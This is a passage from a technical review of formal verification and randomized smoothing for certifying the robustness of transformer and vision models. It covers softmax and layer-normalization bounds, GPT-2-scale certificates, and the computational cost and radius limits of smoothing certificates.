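The ReLU puts a bend in this expression, so a verifier cannot easily propagate it through later layers. Replacing the ReLU with a line of slope α that lies below it removes the bend and gives $(1-\alpha)U_1 + \alpha U_2$. Verifiers already have good ways to choose such slopes.

Liu and colleagues tested models with up to six layers and 512 numbers per token, as well as TinyBERT, a compact four-layer language model. Over 1,400 tasks, again with one altered word, the optimized version matched or beat the 2020 method in all but one. It hardly helped with one layer, but in the best cases it multiplied the certified radius by 3.6 with six layers and by about 2.7 on TinyBERT. The search made verification 34 to 97 times slower.

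The best-case figure of 3.6 is not comparable with the averages from Huang and colleagues, but both groups found that better planes matter more in deeper networks, where error carries over from each layer to the next. Even with better planes, the radius shrinks with depth: on one of the review datasets, the average ℓ∞ radius that Huang and colleagues certified fell from 0.0275 with one layer to 0.0112 with three.

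Liu and colleagues also describe a faster version that picks one of the two planes by comparing how far $U_1 - U_2$ can rise above zero with how far it can fall below. These two distances are always equal under their formulas, so it is unclear what produced the improvement of up to 1.8 times they report for this version.

### Softmax and the other tokens

Softmax turns a row of scores $s_1, \dots, s_K$ into weights,

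$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + \cdots + e^{s_K}}.$$

The softmax denominator contains every score, so changing one token's score changes the weight of every other token. With three tokens whose scores are all 0, each weight is 0.33. If the first score rises to 0.5, the first weight rises to 0.45 and the other two fall to 0.27, though their scores are still 0. A verifier can bound a ReLU neuron by itself because it has one input and one output, whereas softmax over a thousand tokens has a thousand outputs that each depend on all thousand inputs.

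When a verifier reaches softmax, it normally has a range for each token's score and a coefficient $c_i$ that measures how much attention to token $i$ helps the right class. It then needs the smallest possible value of $c_1a_1 + \cdots + c_Ka_K$, where $a_i$ is the attention weight on token $i$. Suppose, for example, that the coefficients are 0, 1 and 2 and every score lies between −0.5 and 0.5.

Taken separately, each weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576. Using the lower limit for every token gives a bound of 0.155 + 2 × 0.155, or 0.466, but those weights don't add up to one. Requiring them to do so raises the bound to 0.579, with weights of 0.576, 0.269 and 0.155. Even this combination cannot occur, because the first weight reaches 0.576 only when the other two are both 0.212.

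Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found the exact minimum. Their theorem says that if one sorts the tokens by coefficient, the minimum occurs with the first $m$ scores at their upper limits and the rest at their lower limits, for some $m$ from 0 to $K$. In the example there are four candidates:

| Scores at their upper limit | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| First | 0.636 |
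| First and second | 0.733 |
| All | 1 |

The exact minimum is therefore 0.636.

The proof has two steps. Write $y_j = e^{s_j}$ and hold every score fixed except one. The quantity to minimize then has the form

$$\frac{c_i y_i + A}{y_i + D},$$

where $A$ and $D$ do not depend on $y_i$. Its derivative is $(c_iD - A)/(y_i+D)^2$, whose sign never changes, so moving $y_i$ to one end of its range cannot raise the value. Repeating this for each score shows that some corner of the box attains the minimum. That still leaves $2^K$ corners. Now let ρ be the minimum value. Extra weight on a token with a coefficient below ρ pulls the weighted average down, and extra weight on a token with a coefficient above ρ pulls it up. The cheap tokens must therefore have their highest scores and the expensive ones their lowest, with a single dividing line between them. For 128 tokens, that leaves 129 candidates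 instead of about 3 × 10³⁸.

Some choice of scores in the box produces this minimum, so no sound method that starts from the same coefficients and ranges can give a tighter bound.

The improvement is large where softmax was the main source of loose bounds. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi trained small attention models to tell handwritten zeros from ones. With each picture cut into 16 tokens and an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03, CROWN certified 20.3% of the correctly classified pictures, and the same verifier with the exact softmax step certified 77.8%. With 49 tokens, the exact step raised the share from 46.5% to 92.5%. On all ten digits at radius 0.02, it raised the share only from 3.3% to 12.9%.

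These models had a single attention block, no layer normalization and a linear classifier on top. When the researchers added a residual connection and a small ReLU network and moved to pictures of clothing, certified accuracy at radius 0.02 went from 5.6% to 14.0%. The models in that test classified about 71% of unaltered pictures correctly. α-CROWN still certified more cases on one multi-head block at radius 0.03, 41.0% against 33.7%. Exact softmax did better on the same block at radius 0.05 and took a fraction of the time.

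### What the score ranges leave out

In a test on artificial attention problems, solving softmax exactly was not enough to keep the bounds tight. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi generated 600 problems for each number of tokens, all with a radius of 0.02. The table compares an earlier softmax bound with the exact minimum. The last two columns give the right answer's average lead, first as proved by the exact method and then as measured under the strongest attack.

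| Tokens | Certified, earlier bound | Certified, exact minimum | Proven lead | Lead under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12.8% | 18.0% | −0.20 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 5.3% | −0.34 | 0.16 |
| 16 | 0% | 0.7% | −0.43 | 0.09 |
| 32 | 0% | 0% | −0.47 | 0.07 |
| 64 | 0% | 0% | −0.51 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0% | 0% | −0.53 | 0.01 |

The exact method certified nothing at 32 tokens or more. Part of the decline reflects a real loss of robustness, because the lead under attack also shrinks towards zero. But that lead stays positive on average, so the attack failed on at least some of the problems that the method could not certify.

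The trained 49-token model reached 92.5% at a larger radius than the sweep used, so the number of tokens is not a barrier in itself. That model used score ranges from CROWN, whereas the sweep used crude ones, found by multiplying the ranges of query and key entries. An exact softmax step cannot recover precision already lost in the score ranges.

The most obvious information lost is how the scores move together. All the scores in a row share one query, so a change to the query may raise or lower them all. Suppose an attacker in the three-token example can only shift all three scores by the same amount. A common shift doesn't change softmax's output, so the weights stay equal and the true minimum is 1. But each score still ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the best bound from these ranges alone is still 0.636.

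The ranges also lose the link between a token's score and its content. The network computes a key and a value from the same token. The key helps determine how much attention the token gets, and the value is the content that attention passes on. A perturbation that increases attention to a token may also make that token more favourable to the right class. A verifier that takes the lowest value and the least favourable score separately combines two worst cases that may never occur together. In a tiny test problem where Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi could measure each loss, the limits on the values accounted for 0.157 of a total gap of 0.205, and the score ranges for the other 0.048.

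Verifiers also minimize each token's row of attention separately and add the results, even though the worst perturbation for one row may be harmless for another. The layers after attention add more error. In another of the tiny problems, the straight-line bounds for a ReLU network after attention left a gap of 0.625 by themselves.

### Dividing by an uncertain spread

Layer normalization subtracts a token's mean $\mu$ from each of its numbers and divides by their standard deviation σ:

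$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The same numbers determine the top and bottom of this fraction, so the two rise and fall together. A verifier that bounds them separately loses that connection.

A token with only two numbers, 0.1 and −0.1, has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, so normalization turns the first number into 1. If an attacker can move each number by up to 0.05, the first still always becomes 1, because it stays the larger of the two. But if the numerator (the first number minus the mean) and the denominator (the standard deviation) are bounded separately, each lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and dividing one range by the other gives anything from 0.33 to 3.

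At a perturbation of 0.1, both numbers could be 0, so the lower bound on the standard deviation is also 0. Software adds a small constant to the variance, typically 0.00001, to prevent division by zero. With that constant, the upper bound on the normalized value is about 63, although the true value never exceeds 1. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried plain intervals on a pretrained transformer in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, and the ranges after layer normalization were about 10¹⁵ wide.

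Early work by Shi and colleagues kept the subtraction of the mean, which is linear, but left out the division by the standard deviation. The standard models that Liu and colleagues verified in 2026 still leave it out. The contest's vision transformers avoid the division by using batch normalization, the fixed rescaling mentioned earlier. Verifying such models gives little evidence about whether a verifier can handle the normalization in a finished language model.

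Zhang and colleagues keep layer normalization and use two facts about its output: the $d$ normalized numbers of a token add up to zero, and their squares add up to at most $d$. From these it follows that

$$|z_k| \le \sqrt{d-1}.$$

In the two-number example, the limit is 1, which is exact. It does not depend on the perturbation or on how loose the earlier bounds were, so errors can no longer grow indefinitely from one layer to the next. In a two-layer test model at a radius of 0.1, adding this rule alone cut the average width of the output bounds from 4,481 to 8.3.

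For networks of realistic size, the limit is too loose to certify much. GPT-2 has 768 numbers per token, so the formula allows each normalized number to lie anywhere between −27.7 and 27.7, although a typical one has a magnitude of about 1. The limit also holds for every input the network could receive, so a verifier could prove a decision from it alone only if the network made the same decision on every input.

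In one of the scaling experiments, the bounds likewise barely changed with the size of the perturbation. In a transformer with 128 numbers per token and 265,000 parameters, the output bounds had an average width of 233 at a radius of 0.01 and 234 at a radius of 0.1. To produce a useful certificate, the verifier needs a bound that tightens as the perturbation shrinks, for example a linear approximation of the normalization near the original input with a proven limit on its error.

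In small networks, sound bounds can remain useful through the standard operations. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) propagated bounds through a small transformer with ordinary softmax and layer normalization. It proved that disabling part of the network removes one skill and preserves another for every point in a region around the original token representations. The bounds handled about nine times as many varying numbers as an exact solver could, and both methods gave the same radius where both applied.

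### Smooth curves and gates

Activation functions are the easiest of these operations to bound, because most take one number and return one number. GELU, which GPT-2 and BERT use in place of ReLU, multiplies its input $x$ by $\Phi(x)$, the Gaussian probability from the smoothing theorem. GELU is smooth, so a verifier cannot divide neurons cleanly into on and off, as it can with ReLU.

It can use tangents and secants instead. A tangent touches the curve at one point, and a secant joins two points on it. Where a curve bends upwards, every tangent lies below it, and the secant between the ends of the range lies above it. Where the curve bends downwards, the roles are reversed. GELU bends upwards between −√2 and √2. For inputs from −1 to 1, the tangent at zero and the secant between the ends give

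$$\frac{x}{2} \;\le\; \mathrm{GELU}(x) \;\le\; \frac{x}{2} + 0.341.$$

When the range is wide enough for the curve to bend both upward and downward, the verifier may have to search for a line that passes through one endpoint of the curve and is tangent to it elsewhere.

Splitting the range tightens the bounds. On the half from 0 to 1, the secant is $0.841x$ and the tangent at 0.5 is $0.868x - 0.088$, so the lines are never more than 0.088 apart. The other half gives the same gap, so one split cuts the largest error to about a quarter of its original size. Splitting a ReLU neuron at zero removes its error, whereas splitting a smooth curve always leaves some. A hard property may therefore need several splits of the same neuron.

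GenBaB, an addition to α,β-CROWN that Shi, Jin and colleagues published in 2025, uses such splits in branch and bound. The obvious place to split a ReLU is at its bend, but a smooth curve has no such point, so GenBaB computes good split points in advance and looks them up during verification. It also estimates which neuron's split would most improve the final bound. The same procedure works for products, where halving the range of $q$ halves the average McCormick gap.

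Gated activations, which are common in recent language models, combine both problems. The network computes two lists of numbers, passes one through a smooth curve and multiplies the result by the other, entry by entry. A verifier must then bound the curve with tangents and secants, and the product with McCormick planes. Any looseness in the curve's bounds widens the range the verifier must assume for one factor of the product.

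The software may also lack a rule that exists in theory. To run α-CROWN on BERT-tiny, a two-layer language model with 4.4 million parameters, Zhang and colleagues had to replace its GELU with a similar function and rewrite its softmax. The altered model classified 90% of its test sentences correctly, compared with 100% for the original on the sentences used to test it. The researchers caution that their timings reflect their own setup and might improve with tuning.

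### The contest's vision transformers

The annual contest is the cleanest test of these methods on whole networks. Its vision-transformer benchmark contains the two models of 68,000 and 76,000 parameters mentioned earlier, with two and three layers. They classify small CIFAR-10 images, and the property to verify is that changing each colour value by up to one brightness step never alters the answer. In 2025 the best tool verified 125 of the 200 instances.

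The 62.5% is the best tool's success rate on a filtered set of pictures, not a certified accuracy. As with TinyImageNet, the proposers had removed pictures that simple bound propagation could already certify. They had also removed pictures on which an attack succeeded, which makes the benchmark easier. The remaining pictures are probably robust but hard to certify. In the 2026 contest, the same tool family solved 80% of the instances on CIFAR-100 networks with more than 30 times as many parameters. The two benchmarks select their pictures differently, but the contrast fits the view that attention hinders verification more than parameter count does.

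Even so, the benchmark is evidence for white-box methods. The proofs cover every pixel at once, pass through several rounds of softmax, and apply to the complete classifier, but they do not cover layer normalization.

### Claims at the scale of GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues report results for much larger models, including BERT-tiny, the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, and only the second layer of the 355-million-parameter version. Most of their certificates concern attention inside the model. They certify that, throughout the perturbation set, the same token keeps the largest attention weight, a chosen group of tokens keeps at least a given share of the attention, or the attention doesn't spread out beyond a given limit. These properties are neither necessary nor sufficient for the model's answer to stay the same.

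Such properties interest people who study how models work. Earlier researchers had identified two attention heads in GPT-2's first layer that detect a repeated name. Zhang and colleagues tested both heads on 60 sentences with a repeated name, at a radius of 0.0005. They certified the main target of attention in all 60 sentences for one head, but in only one sentence for the other.

The perturbation set lets each number in every token's embedding change by up to ε, usually between 0.0005 and 0.002. The two closest tokens in BERT-tiny's vocabulary differ by 0.030 in the coordinate where they differ most. A radius of 0.002 is 7% of that distance, so the set contains no other word.

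To certify which position receives the most attention, the method avoids softmax. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so it is enough to prove that one score stays above the others. Zhang and colleagues keep the difference between two scores as a quadratic polynomial in the perturbation, instead of enclosing each product between planes. In the example where $q$ and $k$ both equal $x$, this gives the correct lower bound of 0, because the product is kept as $x^2$. CROWN bounds each of the 64 products in a GPT-2 score separately, so it misses terms that cancel in the sum. In the second layer, at a radius of 0.001, CROWN certified 0.2% of attention targets. An interval method that first combined the query and key weights certified 26.9%, and the polynomial method certified 47.9%.

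The table gives their main results. The last column is the share of cases in which sampling and a targeted attack found no counterexample.

| Model and property | ε | Reported as certified | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, attention in layer 2 | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% |
| BERT-tiny, sentiment of the sentence | 0.002 | 95% | 98% |
| GPT-2, attention in layer 1 | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% |
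| GPT-2, attention in layer 2 | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% |
| GPT-2, attention in layer 3 | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% |
| Larger GPT-2, attention in layer 2 | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-2, next token | 0.002 | 40% | 90% |

Every row except the one for GPT-2's first layer depends on an estimate. If all the rows were proofs, they would be the strongest results for white-box verification of language models by a wide margin. To get past the earlier layers, Zhang and colleagues replace them with a linear approximation at the original input and add an allowance for its error. A proof needs the largest possible error over the whole perturbation set, but they estimate it by measuring how much the network's gradients vary at 30 sampled points and multiplying the largest value by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. For GPT-2's next token, they also estimate from 20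 samples how far the final layer can move, which they need to rule out the roughly 50,000 less likely tokens.

The largest value in a sample can be lower than the true maximum. With a safety factor of 1.5, an attack broke two of the GPT-2 results that the method had certified. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2, after which their attack found no counterexample to any of the 450 certificates they attempted for the two models' outputs. This is good evidence that errors are rare, but they calibrated the method against only one attack. Unlike in randomized smoothing, no theorem limits the probability of a false certificate, so the results are neither deterministic nor probabilistic certificates in the usual sense.

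Zhang and colleagues note that Lipschitz constants always give a proven limit on the error. In a four-layer test model, that limit was 75 to 2,000 times larger than the sampled estimate, so a verifier that used it could certify hardly anything. At a radius of 0.005, for example, it allowed an error of 125 in the input to the last layer, in a model where normalization keeps numbers below about 2.6 before rescaling.

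Some of the first-layer results are also inconsistent. For the share of GPT-2's attention that falls on chosen tokens, the method certified 95.4% of cases at a radius of 0.001, but only 89.0% survived attack. At 0.005 the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. Zhang and colleagues present this as an advantage of their method and say the attack found perturbations that break the property in cases they had certified. A successful attack is a counterexample, so either those certificates are false or the two figures measure different things.

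The firmest result concerns the main target of attention in BERT-tiny's first layer. No normalization comes between the perturbed numbers and the attention scores there, so the polynomial is exact and its bound needs no sampling. At a radius of 0.001, the method certified 99.4% of cases, and the same share survived attack.

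## What certification costs as models grow

Loose bounds and memory limits are two reasons white-box experiments on transformers stop at a few layers. Smoothing takes thousands of runs of the model for every certificate. Both methods need more computing resources as models grow, but reducing those resources affects their certificates in different ways.

### The price of one smoothing certificate

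A smoothing certificate costs the number of noisy copies times the cost of running the model once. A transformer performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, a multiplication and an addition. With 7 billion parameters and an input of 500 tokens, one run takes

$$2 \times (7\times 10^{9}) \times 500 = 7 \times 10^{12}$$

operations, and 100,000 runs take 7 × 10¹⁷. A processor that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second needs about half an hour for this, for a single input. That covers only the reading. If the model also writes an answer of 200 tokens to each copy, the arithmetic grows by 40%, and the time usually grows by more, because the model has to produce the tokens of each answer one after another.

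A mixture of experts uses only its active parameters to process each token. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so the same certificate would take about seven hours of processor time. At $2 an hour, that is about $15, compared with $1 for the smaller model. The copies do not depend on one another, so a hundred processors could do the work in a hundredth of the time for the same money.

### How the number of copies caps the radius

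Using fewer copies saves money but limits the radius. In theory there is no limit, since, as Cohen and colleagues point out, σΦ⁻¹(p) goes to infinity as p approaches 1. But the certifier has only a lower bound on p, and the best evidence that $n$ copies can supply is a unanimous vote. If the true share were $p$, all $n$ copies would agree with probability $p^n$. The Clopper–Pearson bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability equals α, which is $\alpha^{1/n}$. The largest radius that $n$ copies can certify is therefore

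$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\big(\alpha^{1/n}\big).$$

| Copies | Largest radius, α = 0.001 | Largest radius, α = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ | 1.13σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 2.21σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 2.99σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 3.64σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 4.19σ |

Each extra σ of radius takes far more copies than the last. With α = 0.001, a radius of 3σ takes at least 5,100 copies, 4σ takes 218,000 and 5σ takes 24 million. A smaller α also shrinks the radius more when there are few copies. Moving from the middle column to the right-hand one reduces the radius by a quarter at 100 copies but by less than 5% at 100,000.

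The certifier can raise the cap by adding more noise. Certifying a radius of 1.0 requires a σ of at least 0.67 with 100 copies, but only 0.26 with 100,000. Because noise lowers accuracy, using fewer copies to certify the same radius can make the classifier less accurate.

According to Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, the cap also explains why published curves of certified accuracy often drop suddenly at the end. The Clopper–Pearson bound is usually more conservative than α requires. Voráček removes the excess by drawing an extra random number $w$ between 0 and 1, which changes the bound for a unanimous vote to $(\alpha/w)^{1/n}$. With 100 copies and $w$ = 0.5, this raises the cap only slightly, from 1.50σ to 1.55σ.

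### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Many users only need to know whether a decision is robust within a radius they chose in advance. With σ = 1 and a radius of 0.5, the top class needs 69% of the votes, and 19 unanimous votes are enough to establish that share at α = 0.001, without drawing another 99,981 copies.

*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) therefore samples in stages. It starts with a small batch, stops if the votes are enough to decide whether the input can be certified, and otherwise draws a much larger batch. Each stage could introduce an error, so the method has to divide the permitted error probability α among the stages.

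Voráček goes further and checks after every vote. An ordinary confidence bound is valid for only one look at the data, because each additional look adds another chance of error. Voráček avoids this problem with an imaginary betting game. For each possible value of $p$, a player starts with one coin and bets on the next vote at odds that would be fair if $p$ were the true share. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning one coin into 1,000 is at most one in 1,000. If the player's wealth reaches 1,000, the certifier can rule out that value of $p$ with α = 0.001, no matter how many votes it took.

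On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, this method needed an average of 531 copies to decide on a radius of 0.5 and 2,130 to decide on a radius of 2.0. The staged method needed 1,976 and 4,623 for the same radii. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, the betting method cut the time per ImageNet picture from 123.5 seconds to 24.9, and certified accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points at any radius.

This saving does not weaken the guarantee, but the procedure may have to run for a very long time if the true vote share is close to the required one. It also doesn't help much with finding the radius itself. When Voráček ran the procedure until it had narrowed the vote share to an interval of 0.01, it took about 200,000 copies per picture, twice the usual number.

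### Accepting a smaller radius

Another option is to draw fewer copies and put up with the smaller radius. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* offers a formula for the loss. Compared with an unlimited number of copies, $n$ copies give on average a fraction

$$1 - 1.64\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the radius, where $z = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha/2)$, or 3.29 for α = 0.001. The formula predicts 46% of the full radius from 100 copies, 83% from 1,000 and 95% from 10,000.

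To derive it, the researchers treat the sampling error as Gaussian, so the lower bound falls short of $p$ by about $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. They convert this shortfall into a loss of radius and argue that the loss is nearly the same fraction for every $p$ above 0.7. That is a rough approximation, since the factor calculated separately for each $p$ is 2.5 at 0.7, 1.3 at 0.9, 1.6 at 0.99 and 3.0 at 0.999. The Gaussian treatment also fails when almost all the votes agree, which is when the cap applies.

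They tested the formula on LLaVA 1.6, a vision-language model, using a second model to judge whether each answer was harmful. The radius from 100 copies was about 60% of the radius from 1,000 and about 50% of the radius from 10,000. The formula predicts 56% and 49%, but the caps in the table alone would give 61% and 47% if every vote were unanimous. Most votes were close to unanimous, so the results are weak evidence for the formula.

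The certificates do not depend on the formula, which only predicts the radius. The certifier still computes a Clopper–Pearson bound from the actual votes. The formula is useful for planning, because a few votes can show that a long run would be pointless. However, the abstract understates the loss from using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies when it calls that loss minimal. Going from 10,000 copies to 100 halved the radius and lost about 15% of the certified accuracy.

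On four A100 graphics processors, running up to about 50 copies took no longer than producing one ordinary answer, around 1.6 seconds, because the processors could handle them all together. A hundred copies took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took 38. At that rate, 100,000 copies would take about an hour. The researchers acknowledge that even the first 50 copies would add processing time on a commercial service, which already fills its processors with other customers' requests.

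### Reusing old votes

Developers often compress a model, for example by storing each weight in 8 bits instead of 32. The compressed model is a different function, so the old certificates don't apply to it. *Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) reuses them by running the new model on some of the same noisy copies and counting how often its answer differs from the original model's. If the two models disagree on at most a share ζ of copies, the top class still has at least $p - \zeta$ of the votes, and the radius is at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p-\zeta)$.

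This takes fewer copies because a share near zero is easier to estimate precisely than one near 50%. In one of their examples, reaching the same precision takes 41,500 samples when the true share is 5% and 216,900 when it is 50%.

The method cut the time to certify 500 CIFAR-10 images from 2.91 hours to 0.71 hours. On ImageNet it was only 1.24 to 1.33 times as fast as certifying from scratch. After 20% of the ImageNet model's weights were removed, the pruned and original models disagreed so often that certifying from scratch was faster at two of the three noise levels. The guarantee remains sound, and its error probability is the sum of those of the two steps. But the method requires that the same inputs have already been fully certified on a nearly identical model. It therefore suits a developer who re-tests each new version, but not a service that constantly receives new inputs.

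*Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing* adapts the idea to CLIP, where the user changes the classifier by rewriting the class descriptions. The adapted method was between 0.94 and 1.68 times as fast as ordinary smoothing. A simpler method, which stores the image network's output for each noisy copy on disk and reuses it for any new set of descriptions, was 46 times as fast and just as sound. This reuse is possible because CLIP's image network doesn't take descriptions as input. Fitting a Gaussian distribution to the stored outputs and sampling from it made certification 137 times as fast, but the researchers say this version provides no provable certificate.

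### Making each run cheaper

The single vision transformer of Lei and colleagues, which denoises and classifies in one pass, reduces the computation in each run, not the number of runs. With 10,000 copies, it certified an ImageNet picture in 6 seconds on one graphics processor. A separate diffusion model and classifier took 3 minutes 52 seconds, and a method that denoises in several steps and takes repeated votes took 52 minutes. The paper's headline figure is an average 85-fold saving, but the single transformer was about 39 times faster than the separate diffusion model and classifier.

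The theorem applies to any model, so the guarantee still holds for this one. The computation shifts to training, which includes a special pre-training stage and separate fine-tuning for every noise level. In the same experiments, increasing the number of copies from 10,000 to 100,000 raised the time from 6 seconds to 53 but improved certified accuracy by at most one point at any radius.

Lin and colleagues report some of the largest speedups, but their method loses the guarantee because it samples from an approximation instead of running the network on noisy copies of the input. It cut certification time from 123.5 seconds to 10.8 on ImageNet, and from 691 seconds to 1.4 for a small network on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

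Their own results show that the approximation can be badly wrong. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, they applied ordinary smoothing to a network trained without noise and certified 8.4% of pictures at radius 0 and none at radius 1.0. They report 85.4% and 75.2% for their own method, also without noise training. A radius of 1.0 at this noise level requires the top class to win at least 97.7% of the votes. In 100,000 real votes per picture, the right class almost never did, so most of the reported certificates cannot be true of the classifier defined by real noise and voting. The approximation probably fails because it treats the network as linear around the picture. That is reasonable for slight noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 picture by a distance of about 28.

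### What fills a verifier's memory

A white-box verifier bounds each quantity with a linear function that has one coefficient for every number in the layer the backward substitution has reached. The final check on the cat picture needs only nine such functions, one for each rival class. But CROWN also needs a range for every value that enters a ReLU, a softmax or a product along the way, and each range needs its own coefficients. These coefficients form matrices that fill the memory, with one row for each quantity to be bounded and one column for each number in the earlier layer.

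The smallest GPT-2 has 12 attention heads per layer and reads up to 1,024 tokens, so one layer computes up to 12 × 1,024², or about 12.6 million, attention scores. Each score can depend on all 1,024 × 768 numbers that represent the text, about 786,000. The full matrix of coefficients for the scores' lower bounds has nearly 10¹³ entries and would take up about 40 terabytes at four bytes each, while the model's weights take up half a gigabyte. GPT-2 lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens, so storing only the coefficients that can be nonzero would take about 13 terabytes. The upper bounds need a second matrix of the same size.

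A verifier can compute the rows in batches instead of holding them all at once. A batch of a thousand rows takes about 3 gigabytes, which fits easily on the graphics processors used in the verification contest, but each layer then requires 12,600 batches. Each row takes about as much arithmetic as one run of the layers beneath it, so lower bounds for the scores in all 12 layers would take roughly 10¹⁹ operations, or eight hours at the speed assumed earlier. A smoothing certificate for the same model and 1,024 tokens, with 100,000 copies, takes about a minute.

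The gap widens with longer inputs. Doubling the number of tokens quadruples the number of scores and doubles the number of coefficients in each row, so memory and arithmetic both grow eightfold, while the computation for smoothing roughly doubles.

The verifier can get the score ranges with less computation by bounding the 1.6 million query and key entries in a layer and multiplying their ranges, which cuts the number of rows to an eighth. But this gives the crude ranges described earlier, and even an exact softmax step cannot recover the lost precision.

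### Spreading the work over several processors

Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two techniques that developers use to train models too large for one processor. One is tensor parallelism, in which each processor holds part of every weight matrix and coefficient matrix. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, using two processors cut peak memory per processor from 26.8 gigabytes to 13.5.

In deeper networks, some ReLUs fall inside the divided part. Computing a tight range for each one would require another backward substitution, with the processors exchanging data at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals instead, which caused the large error in the six-layer digit classifier mentioned earlier.

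Their other technique, fully sharded data parallelism, splits only the storage of the weights. Each processor keeps half of every weight matrix, fetches the other half just before it needs the full matrix, and deletes that half immediately after use. The arithmetic is the same as on a single processor, so the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by 34% to 39% in wide networks, for example from 16.7 to 10.2 gigabytes in one with eight layers.

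Adding processors would bring diminishing returns. For $d$ layers of width $h$ on $P$ processors, Vorobyov and Ilyushin estimate the peak on each processor as

$$h^2\left(\frac{d}{P} + 1 + C\right),$$

where $C$ is the number of coefficient matrices in memory at one time. Only the term $d/P$ shrinks as $P$ grows. With eight layers and two coefficient matrices, even an unlimited number of processors would leave each of them with 30% of the single-processor load. For GPT-2 the saving would be trivial, since the weights are such a small part of the total.

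### Why the slopes are the bottleneck

Once a verifier optimizes its bounds and splits cases, slopes become the main use of memory. α-CROWN stores a separate slope for each combination of unstable neuron, bounded quantity and case. A graphics processor is fast only if it works on many cases at once, so the slopes for all of those cases must be in memory together.

The weights of the six-layer digit classifier take up 1.5 megabytes, but its slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes with about 4,000 cases in a batch. Dividing the weights between two processors saved no memory and added 4 megabytes for communication. One of the contest's vision transformers, with 0.3 megabytes of weights, needed a gigabyte of memory. In the largest CIFAR-100 network, the weights took up 95 megabytes and the slopes more than 4 gigabytes.

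Smaller batches reduce memory use but require more rounds. With 512 cases per batch, the digit classifier needed only 212 megabytes. Vorobyov and Ilyushin suggest dividing the slopes among processors as the next step, which is mathematically possible because the cases can be bounded separately. A verifier could also use one slope for several quantities, but the bounds would be looser.

Attention would add many more variables of this kind. One GPT-2 layer multiplies about 800 million pairs of query and key entries. If each product had its own mixture of bounding planes, the mixtures alone would take 3.2 gigabytes for one property in one case.

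### What more money buys

Smoothing a model the size of Kimi K3 takes seven hours and $15 per input. Certifying every request would be impractical, but an audit of 300 inputs would cost about $4,500. A certifier who can afford only 100 noisy copies of each input still gets a valid certificate, and knows beforehand that its radius cannot exceed 1.5σ.

A verifier can also exchange memory for time or extra processors without changing its bounds, but it needs far more computation than smoothing. For GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, a single round of bounds on the attention scores takes hundreds of times as much arithmetic as smoothing. The shortcuts that make verification practical, such as intervals, crude score ranges and shared slopes, all loosen the bounds, and in a deep network this can mean the verifier returns only "unknown". Even without these shortcuts, CROWN's bounds can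 be too loose, and tightening them requires branch and bound, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

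## How large a perturbation can be certified on large inputs

Randomized smoothing can certify a model of any size, given enough noisy copies of the input, but the certificate may cover only changes too small to matter. This problem is worst when an attacker may slightly alter every pixel of a large image.

### A third of a brightness step

An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has $d$ = 150,528 colour values. If an attacker may move each value by up to ε, the most distant altered picture is one in which every value moves by the full ε, and its ℓ2 distance from the original is $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. An ℓ2 certificate of radius $R$ therefore guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only

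$$R_\infty = \frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees that the prediction stays the same when every value changes by up to 0.0013, or 0.33/255. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole steps of 1/255, so the original is the only image they can store within that ℓ∞ radius. The ℓ2 certificate also covers other images, such as those that differ from the original by one step in about 16,000 values.

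CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values, with a square root of about 55, so the conversion costs seven times less.

| ℓ∞ limit | ℓ2 radius needed, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 radius needed, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.52 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.04 |
| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues certified 38.1% of pictures at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5 and 13.1% at 3.0. A radius of 12.2 is far too large to certify this way. With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, so reaching 12.2 would require σ of at least 3.2, over three times the range from black to white. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested the same diffusion model and classifier at σ = 2.0. Together they classified 46.8% of unaltered pictures correctly, and only 26.8% could be certified at any radius.

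### Three limits on smoothing

Gaussian noise works well for ℓ2 perturbations, and Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might work equally well for other perturbation sets. In 2020, three groups proved limits on this approach for ℓ∞ perturbations.

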